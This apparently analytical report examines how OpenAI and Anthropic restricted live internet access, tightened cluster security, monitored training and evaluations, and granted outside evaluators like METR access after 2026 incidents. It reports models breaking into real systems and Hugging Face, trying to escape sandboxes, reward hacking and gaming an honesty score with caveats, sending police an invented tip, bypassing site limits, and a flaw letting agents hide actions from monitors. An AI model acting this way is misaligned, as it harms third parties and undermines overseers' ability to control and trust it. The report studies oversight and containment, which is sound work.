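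By late October, OpenAI had made large-scale security testing part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. It had also reserved "substantial" computing power for continuous testing. Researchers may therefore have to wait for test results and have fewer chips for their own experiments. OpenAI's statement gives no figures for any delay or for the amount of computing power reserved.

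### Stored pages and simulated applications

OpenAI replaced the live web with a large collection of saved web pages that models can search. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models also get browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer as a person would. All of these run in a secure environment with no link to the live internet. An agent can communicate only with other agents that are authorized.

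In an invented example, a researcher wants a model to learn to book train tickets. The model types a query into its browser, and the index returns a list of stored pages. When the model opens a timetable, it gets the copy OpenAI saved, perhaps weeks earlier. The steps so far work without an outside connection.

A saved page can't process a booking, so the researcher also needs a simulated application, a program that behaves like a railway's booking site but has invented seats and prices. The model fills in the form, the application records the booking, and a scoring program checks the date, route and price.

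If the model requests a page that OpenAI didn't save, it presumably gets an error. The more pages a task needs, the more likely this is to happen. Suppose a task needs 20 pages and the collection holds 98 percent of the pages that models request. If the gaps are random, about a third of attempts will run into at least one missing page. With 99.9 percent coverage, about 2 percent will. Missing pages can also distort training, because the model gets a low score for a failure it didn't cause.

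The simulated applications also need continuing work. A researcher who once had a model use a live site now needs a simulated copy of it, or a task that existing copies support. This hardly affects research on mathematics or fixing code, but it is a much larger burden for someone studying how agents handle hundreds of different websites.

OpenAI says it enforces the boundary through the infrastructure around the agent, and designs it to hold even when the agent makes sustained, sophisticated attempts to bypass it. IT Home lists a cloud-level boundary as well as the sandboxes and network controls that OpenAI specified in August. These layers partly solve the engineer's problem with thousands of researchers. If the outer layers hold, one person's careless change to an environment doesn't put the model online, so OpenAI has less need to approve every change in advance.

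### Offline models and remote researchers

Adler described an air gap, which separates a whole data centre from outside networks. OpenAI's policy restricts what the model can reach, but a researcher can still direct experiments remotely. The table compares both with the August rules.

| Arrangement | What the model can reach | Where researchers work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules in August | Stored pages, and live pages in some approved cases | Anywhere with an approved connection |
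| Training without live internet access | Stored pages, simulated applications and tools inside a closed network | Anywhere with an approved connection |
| The air gap Adler described | Only what is inside the data centre | Inside the data centre |

For remote work, the lab needs a connection that the researcher can use and the model can't. The researcher might log in to a guarded entry point and send instructions for a job, such as which model to use, which tasks to give it and how many chips to use. A scheduling program inside the closed network then starts the job. The model has access to its tasks and tools but not to the connection that carried the instructions, and the researcher later reads the scores through the same entry point. News reports on the policy don't describe OpenAI's actual system, but a private line from an office to a data centre would be enough, since it doesn't have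 to pass through the public internet.

A thief who takes over a researcher's account can also get in through the researcher's remote connection, so OpenAI still needs short-lived permissions, approval from a second person and limits on outgoing data. Offline training therefore provides less isolation than RAND's SL5 requires for research.

OpenAI can also stop jobs from outside the experiment. According to IT Home, a system called Control Room can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of receiving a stop command. OpenAI built it into the inference infrastructure so that it doesn't depend on each team writing its own shutdown mechanism, which makes it one of the few recent controls that should save researchers work. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to decide to stop the run, and IT Home does not specify who may give the command.

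### Metrics, logging and authentication

OpenAI reduced its connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, because researchers who direct jobs remotely need to get information back.

Metrics are the numbers a run produces as it goes, such as the model's average score or the number of failed chips. If they arrive late, a broken run keeps using chips. If a lab exported metrics only once an hour, a run on 5,000 chips that broke at a random moment would waste an average of about 2,500 chip-hours before anyone could notice.

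A score might fall because the model is getting worse, a simulated website has stopped loading, or the scoring program has a fault. The researcher usually has to read transcripts and error messages in the logs to find out which. Authentication confirms the identity of a person or program. If it fails, researchers can't log in, and a running job may be unable to load the next file it needs.

After OpenAI's testers found weaknesses in almost all of these services, the company patched software, tightened network restrictions and told its vendors, so some of the services presumably relied on other companies' products. OpenAI could run its own versions of these products inside the closed network, but its engineers would have to maintain them, and researchers might lose charts or search features they were used to.

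It is unclear which of these connections remain in place since October 1. A model that can't open a website could still reach the internet by exploiting a flaw in a logging service that can contact an outside company. By November OpenAI was describing whole clusters as cut off from the internet, which suggests that it had moved the remaining services inside the clusters or put them on private links.

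### What research loses and gains

OpenAI accepts that live access helps teach models to browse and to use other web-based skills. A stored copy of the web goes out of date, which matters most for subjects that change quickly. If a programming library's commands change in October, a model trained on documentation saved in August will learn commands that no longer work. OpenAI can save the page again, but somebody has to notice that it has changed.

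Live services are harder to replace, even with simulated applications. Real websites log people out and run slowly, and a simulated shop that always works gives a model no practice at recovering when a real one fails. UNN, citing TechCrunch, reports that nobody yet knows how well the offline web will work compared with the open internet. OpenAI has a commercial reason to find out, because it builds many of its new models to run agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use applications for people.

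According to Engadget, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations need it. Cyber evaluations are the most likely examples. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that AISI had given agents internet access during one such evaluation so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. After some agents acted outside their task, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, and was able to resume most evaluation work around October 1.

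Testing a model without live internet access can make it look less dangerous than it is. An attacker can look up new information halfway through a task, so a model that fails offline might succeed when an attacker uses it online. Evaluators could add the likely information to the stored pages, but they would have to guess what the model would look for. If they add a lot, they may give the model more help than an attacker would find.

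Offline training should also make results easier to repeat. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 500 web tasks in September and an improved version in October. If website changes have broken 20 of the tasks by then, the second model's score could drop by up to four percentage points, which could hide the whole improvement. With a fixed set of stored pages, the researcher can test both models on the same tasks, and a colleague can repeat the comparison next year.

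A stored copy of the web also lets researchers leave out pages that contain the answers to a test. On the live internet, a model can score well by finding a published answer instead of solving the problem, and answers may appear online between one test and the next.

OpenAI can't get the full benefit of both fresh pages and repeatable results from a single collection of saved pages. If it updates the pages every week, scores from different weeks are no longer strictly comparable, and if it never updates them, the tasks become less like the real web over time. It could keep dated versions, using an old one for comparisons and the latest for training. This would take more storage, and researchers would have to record which version they used, but these drawbacks seem small compared with being unable to repeat an experiment.

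Researchers could have had most of these gains without disconnecting the model, by choosing to test on saved pages. The policy makes saved pages the only option, which is mostly a loss for researchers who would have preferred the live web.

### The condition for restoring access

OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI has given three reasons for the ban: the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems, and internet infrastructure security. OpenAI can work on the first two, but the third depends largely on how well other organizations protect their systems. The ban could therefore continue even if OpenAI's models and monitors improve greatly.

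According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, OpenAI says it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet". This wording leaves room for exceptions. For example, OpenAI could let models read only one documentation site. None of the reports describes a way for researchers to request an exception or names anyone who would decide.

More testing may not tell OpenAI clearly when it is safe to reconnect. If something never happens in n independent trials, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 failed attempts to escape, the chance of success could still be as high as 0.3 percent per attempt. A large training run can give a model millions of tasks, and although very few should lead to an escape attempt, researchers can't easily measure the number.

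OpenAI's results so far are weaker evidence than 1,000 attempts that all failed outright. OpenAI says the testers found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding from its monitors. They may still have found routes that were harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect, so the monitors are an important part of the defence.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, reported on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the organizations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. These findings give some reason to doubt the monitors, which supports keeping frontier models offline for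 now, even though researchers lose access to the live web.

On November 18 OpenAI restated that its frontier training environments have no live internet access. IT Home reports that the company also acknowledged that requiring safety cases throughout training slows its releases, but said they give it more confidence. But once OpenAI deploys a model internally, its staff can give the model wider access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk, and at that stage it relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

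It makes sense to restrict a model most during development because, as OpenAI pointed out in October, it may not have finished its safety and alignment training. But this also delays tests on live websites. If a model books tickets reliably on simulated sites but fails on real ones, its developers may not find out until they have finished training it, and fixing the problem could take another run. Researchers who want an earlier answer can presumably test an older, already released model on live sites, though its results may not carry over to the new one.

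## Anthropic's controls on its clusters and training environments

Anthropic began tightening security on its research clusters in early April 2026, about three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It did not describe this work until August 31, after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests at an outside evaluator. The spring measures were not a response to the summer's incidents, although the late announcement can make them look like one.

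### The spring security drive

Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic gives three reasons. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were running AI agents at a scale that older access rules and monitoring couldn't handle. The company was adding infrastructure so quickly that a security effort of fixed size would have fallen behind.

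Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic says the engineers moved in the spring and most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the engineers' move as new in late August.

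The teams could return only when they met strict exit criteria, which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes as security criteria. Such criteria are better than a fixed end date for getting the work finished, but they make planning harder because a researcher who leaves an experiment half done can't tell colleagues when it will resume.

If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks each on the drive, Anthropic used 1,500 weeks of their time, or about 29 person-years. Most of that time came out of product work. The effect on research depends on how many researchers changed jobs and for how long, and Anthropic has published neither figure.

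No Anthropic researcher appears to have described publicly, even anonymously, how the drive affected their work, and the press coverage relies on the company's posts. The lack of accounts is weak evidence that the controls caused little trouble, since researchers may not have talked to reporters. Anthropic's statement that security took priority over research is stronger evidence, and it suggests that some research had to wait.

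### Connections, accounts and internal services

Anthropic set its computing clusters to deny outbound connections by default, a rule OpenAI had described in June 2024. Anthropic lists this change as a result of the 2026 drive, so at least some of its clusters had probably allowed unapproved connections until then.

Anthropic's 2025 bandwidth limit slows large transfers, but the new rule also stops small ones. For example, the limit would hardly have affected a job that downloads a 2-megabyte list of test questions from a university's website, but the new rule makes the job fail. If the job downloads the questions only after training a model for three days, the researcher may not discover the problem until then.

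A lab can avoid many of these failures by recording its clusters' connections for a month before it turns on the block, then approving the harmless ones. But a job that runs once every three months has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in those records. Anthropic's post does not explain how the company chose its approved connections, who can add one or how long a request takes.

Anthropic also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. An engineer can give an overnight program access that lasts only as long as the job, but someone has to build and maintain that arrangement. The restriction on customer data matters most to researchers who study how people use Claude. They may have to work from samples or summaries that another team prepares, and ask again if something important is missing.

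Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without such checks, a service may answer any request from inside the company's network, so an intruder who controls one machine can query many others. Each program usually gets a digital certificate that proves its identity. A researcher who writes a small scoring service for one experiment may therefore have to register it before other services accept its requests. This is inconvenient for short experiments, but a lab can automate much of the process.

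Anthropic also retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. Old services are often poorly maintained, which makes them attractive to attackers, but they tend to stay running because someone's experiment still depends on them. When a service is retired, the researcher has to move the experiment or give it up. Someone who wants to repeat a result from the previous year may have to rebuild part of the system that produced it.

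Two other measures probably interrupt researchers less. Anthropic tightened the sandboxes that its workloads run in and expanded the monitoring of individual machines to reveal unexpected behaviour as it happens. The extra records may also help researchers find out why a job failed.

### Agents with weaker safeguards

In late August, Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than its new rules required. For instance, a researcher might start an agent from an old script that bypasses monitoring. A control in the inference system could automatically refuse the request or add the missing monitor.

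The word "accidentally" matters because some research requires deliberately weak safeguards. Researchers can't learn how a badly trained model behaves if a monitor stops it at the first sign of misbehavior. Anthropic has not described how a researcher would get permission for such work.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a way to test misbehaving models safely. The company trained a model to misbehave, then tested it in scenarios where another language model simulated the response to every action, so the misbehaving model had no real system to damage. Simulated responses can be unrealistic, however, so a researcher has to check that the model is reacting to the situation and not to an obvious mistake in the simulation.

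For most other internal use of frontier agents, Anthropic expanded its offline monitoring, which examines records after the agent has acted. Offline monitoring doesn't delay researchers, but it can't prevent the actions it detects.

### Faults in the training tasks

Anthropic stopped work in 2026 because of both security faults, which let a model reach something it shouldn't, and faults in training tasks, which reward the model for the wrong behaviour.

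| When | What Anthropic stopped | Why | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, for roughly a month | Changes to production training environments | Faulty tasks, scoring and code | Repair and recertification |
| Summer, briefly for internal tests | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Weak containment and monitoring | Live monitoring and stronger isolation |
| Summer, for several weeks | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Weak containment and monitoring | A new classifier, with manual review in some cases |
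| Announced October 9 | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites | Confidence that monitoring is reliable |

During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix, the set used in its main training runs. The problems ranged from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, to broken tasks and misconfiguration. The figure doesn't measure how many environments gave models a route to the internet. It also doesn't measure what share of training was faulty, because it counts environments regardless of how much they were used.

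The freeze came after Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and had learned to add excessive caveats to raise its honesty score. Anthropic resumed from a copy saved before the model learned these habits. A month's freeze on changes can save researchers time if it prevents several such losses.

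Anthropic had also found that some runs accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company traced this to misconfigurations in its training software and rebuilt the software during the freeze. Environments and their scoring rules must now follow an agreed specification. Researchers can probably adapt an ordinary coding task fairly easily, but anyone who invents a new kind of task may have to wait for engineers to extend the specification.

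Every repaired environment had to be recertified before it could enter another training run. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Stricter criteria will also delay some good environments. Suppose a lab has 1,000 environments, of which 100 are faulty, and its detector flags 90 of the faulty ones and 60 sound ones. The owners of the 60 sound environments have to prove that nothing is wrong. If reviewers dismiss warnings readily, those owners get back to work sooner, but some of the 90 faulty environments go back into training. A more accurate detector would help both owners and reviewers, and Anthropic expects to work with environment owners to build one.

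Faults in training tasks can lead to security problems. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

This is good evidence that heavy exposure to faulty tasks can make a model dangerous, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a much smaller share of the environments are faulty. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to the summer's incidents, though it does not claim that they are the only cause of its models' misbehaviour. In September it said that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove faulty environments.

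### The summer pause

The spring drive largely missed evaluations, especially those at outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the incidents it disclosed on July 30 took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which it began on July 23 after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

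Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and built a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to leave it, or unexpected internet access. If it detects any of these, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. The internal evaluations were running again by August 31.

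A classifier that ends tasks can distort an evaluation by flagging harmless actions. If it wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and a task takes 200 actions, it will end about 2 percent of harmless attempts. Longer attempts are more likely to be cut off, and these may include ones in which the model would have solved a hard problem. Researchers would do better to report interrupted attempts separately than to count them as failures.

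Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It had to modify the classifier before using it in training, because a model that gets a low score whenever the classifier catches it may learn to evade detection instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic doesn't explain how it modified the classifier. One option is to leave flagged attempts out of the scoring, which wastes the computing power used on them but makes training less likely to teach the model to evade detection.

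Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review, and others needed an updated version of the classifier. A researcher waiting for a manual review can write clearer instructions, test the environment and answer the reviewer's questions, while one waiting for the classifier can do little until another team finishes the update. The post doesn't give the number of environments in either group or describe a way for researchers to appeal if their environment fails its review.

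This pause was probably already under way when Anthropic suggested in August that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, since its August 31 post describes changes from the previous month and says that most RL had resumed after several weeks. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's, but its statement was misleading about how much of its own training it had stopped.

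### Internal evaluations without the live internet

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had done things it should not have on real websites, such as submitting sensitive forms and getting around data access limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the cases far less serious than those it had reported in July and September.

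Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It had previously cut off access only in some high-risk and cyber evaluations. The wider cutoff was to last until Anthropic could confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably caught this behaviour.

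One case shows why monitoring after the fact was not enough. On July 18, Claude sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later, a delay the police department called "unacceptable".

Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and switched others to offline versions. Developers use public web search tests to compare their models, and these tests normally run on the live internet, so offline scores are less reliable for comparison. Suppose a rival's model scores 72 percent on the live test and Claude scores 68 percent offline. Researchers can't tell whether Claude is worse or the offline copy is missing useful pages. They could run an older Claude model offline and compare its score with its earlier live score. If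 it also loses four points, the missing pages may explain the gap, though a newer model might lose more because it searches more widely.

Offline tests can also encourage the behaviour Anthropic wants to prevent. The company found that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and a task becomes impossible if the only page with its answer is missing. Researchers therefore have to check that each task still has a solution after they move it offline. They should be able to automate this check for simple factual questions, but a person will probably have to attempt the tasks that involve several sites.

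The cutoff differs from OpenAI's October policy, which removed live access from frontier training but left it possible in some evaluations. News accounts of Anthropic's decision describe no such ban in training. They also describe none for researchers' everyday use of agents, although one of the reported cases happened while a company researcher was using Claude. Anthropic instead restricted the agents' internet tools and added measures that detect and block the unwanted behaviour. An agent asked to collect public data may therefore stop partway through, leaving the researcher to finish by hand.

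The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the new measures blocked every known case in Anthropic's tests. As with OpenAI's monitors, this is limited evidence that they would work on unfamiliar cases. Anthropic could learn more by having people who didn't design the measures invent new cases, including harmless ones. The harmless cases would show how often the measures interrupt legitimate research, which matters if Anthropic is to keep them after evaluations go back online.

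## Outside evaluators, contractors and co-authors

People outside a lab can find faults that its own staff miss or would rather not publish. They may need unreleased models, internal records or frank conversations with employees to do this, and each person given such access is someone else a thief could target. During 2026, frontier labs imposed stricter rules on most outside testers but let a few see much more.

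### A contractor shared by three labs

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real organizations' systems during security tests. ITPro reports that Irregular, an Israeli startup, was the outside testing company in all three cases. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company. Anthropic also traced its incidents to a misconfigured environment outside the company. Irregular's role in OpenAI's case is less clear. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes the test that led to the Hugging Face attack as internal, so Irregular may have supplied the test without running it.

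Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. That may be true of its own clusters, but the company also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. In practice, this left a contractor to contain models running without their usual cyber safeguards.

Occasional checks would probably have missed the problem. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts a day would have needed about 200 working days, on average, to find one of the six.

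When several labs use the same contractor, one mistake can affect all of them, and a thief who breaks into the contractor may reach several labs' models. But a contractor that corrects a fault for one client can also correct it for the others. Labs may have little choice, since few companies can run difficult cyber tests on frontier models.

### Anthropic's rules for outside tests

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and had resumed them by August 31. If the pause began on July 23, when the company started reviewing its past tests, it lasted at most 39 days. That is a long time for an evaluator to lose before a model's release, because the lab might not delay the release to make up for it.

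Anthropic asked all organizations testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices before they could resume testing. By default, each test must run in a sealed environment with no internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model. The tester has to confirm this before every evaluation, and should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.

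If a team runs 50 evaluations and each takes two hours to check, the checks take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's time. A large testing company can automate much of this and spread the cost over several clients, but a university group that evaluates one model a year can't.

Testers must also confirm that each task has a solution. The instructions must state which systems the model may target, what it may do and which networks it may use. Anthropic wants testers to phrase these limits as orders, such as "Do not use the internet." If testers wrongly tell the model that it has no internet access, it could mistake a real system for part of the exercise.

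Writing the limits down takes a few minutes. But if every set of instructions has to include them, evaluators can't use a cyber evaluation to test whether a model will respect a limit nobody has mentioned, as a considerate employee would.

Continuous monitoring is probably the hardest requirement for a small team. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must end the test and alert a person if the model exceeds its limits. To keep someone available for all 168 hours of the week, three people would each have to be on call for 56 hours. If they ran tests only during a 40-hour working week, a series that needed a week of continuous running would take more than four weeks.

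Anthropic allows exceptions to the internet ban. It works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Anthropic has good reason to take part, since its model could harm someone else's systems, but taking part also gives it a say in how realistic a test of its own product is. The published practices don't describe how Anthropic checks that testers follow the rules, or who would settle a disagreement over an exception.

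ITPro also carries a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before the model's release, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute had had its own incident with Mythos 5 that summer. The decision could have been due to security, a short release schedule or a dispute over terms.

### Access for independent security researchers

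Security researchers who want to use Claude on other people's software face separate conditions. Claude's ordinary safeguards block some legitimate security work, such as confirming that an attack on a known flaw succeeds. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes those safeguards for people whose identity and work the company has checked. The program has offered three levels of access since October 2026.

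| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, building attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

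An organization that wants Specialized Access, the least restricted level, must attest that it uses company accounts, devices it controls, outbound network controls and background checks. It also needs phishing-resistant logins, single sign-on and malware protection. It must change any access keys for its programs at least every seven days. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and expects applicants to list the work they can't do with Red Team Access.

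Individuals can't apply for the two upper levels, however good their record. This excludes freelance researchers, volunteers who maintain free software, and people who earn rewards by reporting flaws. Defense Access lets them confirm a flaw but not develop attack tools. The two tasks can be hard to separate because the clearest proof of a flaw is often a working attack.

Small companies have limited ways to qualify for Red Team Access. A testing firm can do so with one year's registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. A one-person firm cannot meet the two-tester requirement, but it could instead show that it has recently received credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. It would still need outbound network controls and the other safeguards.

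Universities count as organizations, but a research group may struggle to meet the device rule if its students use their own laptops. The evidence requirements suit in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams better than academics. Three independent researchers who work together from different countries would probably have to form a company first.

The conditions have a sensible purpose, because a thief who took over a freelancer's account would get a model with weaker safeguards, and a managed device makes that theft harder. But the equipment doesn't have to come from an employer. Anthropic could lend approved individuals a locked-down laptop or a remote workstation, which would satisfy the device and network rules and leave only the background check to arrange.

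Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A researcher who has found an unfixed flaw may not want a description of it stored on another company's systems. Some organizations are exempt from data retention, but an individual is unlikely to get an exemption.

Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days with better evidence. People who qualify only for a lower level receive it while Anthropic considers the rest of their application. These rules are clearer than anything OpenAI has published for its own researchers whose workloads fail a review. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it judges that someone has violated its policies. The programme relaxes only cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help someone studying how well Claude refuses dangerous biology requests.

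### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has far more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It wanted the evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it did, without publishing information that could help criminals or competitors.

METR's team has six people. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. An engineer can therefore mention a problem that nobody had thought to ask about, and METR doesn't have to know in advance which document to request.

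METR's team still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to an outside review, but it could prevent METR from reading the conversations behind an incident on a customer's account. If lawyers direct part of the company's investigation into an incident, legal privilege may also prevent METR from seeing some of the most informative documents.

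Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its models' architecture secret, since a rival could copy a good design, but the design can also affect safety. If a new model did much more of its reasoning internally instead of writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would miss more. METR might notice the change in behaviour but be unable to learn its cause.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the same three closed subjects among those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

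An earlier review suggests that this can work. In October 2025, METR (2025) examined evidence behind an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and concluded that the public version's redactions were justified on balance. METR can now choose its own subjects, which is likely to produce more disagreements over what to remove than reviewing Anthropic's own report did.

The terms took some negotiation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

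Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at a middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

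METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that METR keeps from most of its own staff. The strictest level makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can check a conclusion.

METR's *Updates* records two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which criminals stole a key for using public models and later probed the organization's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic's laptops should reduce the risk from such attacks, because the team can read confidential files without moving them to METR's network.

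### Six evaluators and one large company

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that the comparison works against Anthropic, since a large bank gets teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He welcomed the access but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wanted it to grow as models become more capable.

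METR's six-person team can notice a common fault fairly reliably by reading a sample of Anthropic's documents, but it could easily miss a rare one. Suppose Anthropic's staff produce 300 relevant documents a week and each takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 150 of the team's 240 weekly working hours, leaving 90 for its own tests. If the team instead read 60 documents chosen at random, it would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of 15 that revealed a serious fault. If only one document revealed the fault, the chance would be 20 percent.

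METR's earlier work supports part of the case for small teams. In March 2026 it reported that one staff member had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. The later review at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research took two people three weeks. Krell would probably accept these results, since he said small audits find real problems in the areas they reach, but he objects to treating the areas they don't reach as safe.

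Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have answered Krell directly. METR has said its report will openly describe the scope, access and limitations of its work, which at least lets readers see what it left out. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests partly address Krell's point, because a team can write a test once and run it on every new model. They help less with incident reports and management decisions, which someone has to read.

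John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other labs would do the same, though he did not address the number of evaluators.

Anthropic's reluctance to share secrets is a more likely obstacle to a larger team of outside evaluators than the demand on its researchers' time. If six evaluators each ask five questions a day and an answer takes 20 minutes, Anthropic's staff spend ten hours a day answering them, a little more than one full-time job. At that rate, 30 evaluators would need only about six employees' time.

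The bank comparison is also weak because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gives it access voluntarily. METR's *Featured Research* says the organization accepts no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need of Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic's permission to continue the work.

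### OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of organizations but argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

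OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, saved versions of models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. An assessor has to justify each request, much as a researcher must justify a connection on a cluster that blocks connections by default. It also can't easily ask for a record it doesn't know exists. At Anthropic, METR's team starts with roughly the access of a risk assessor, except for the closed subjects.

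OpenAI may still be more open in some respects. Its source code could reveal more about a model's design than Anthropic lets METR see, depending on which code OpenAI shares. OpenAI has also brought in four organizations with different specialities, while only METR has Anthropic's highest level of access. Goodfire, for example, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training.

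Apollo's agreement is the best documented. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, so Krell's complaint about numbers applies there too. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against the company, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether any model has tried it during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

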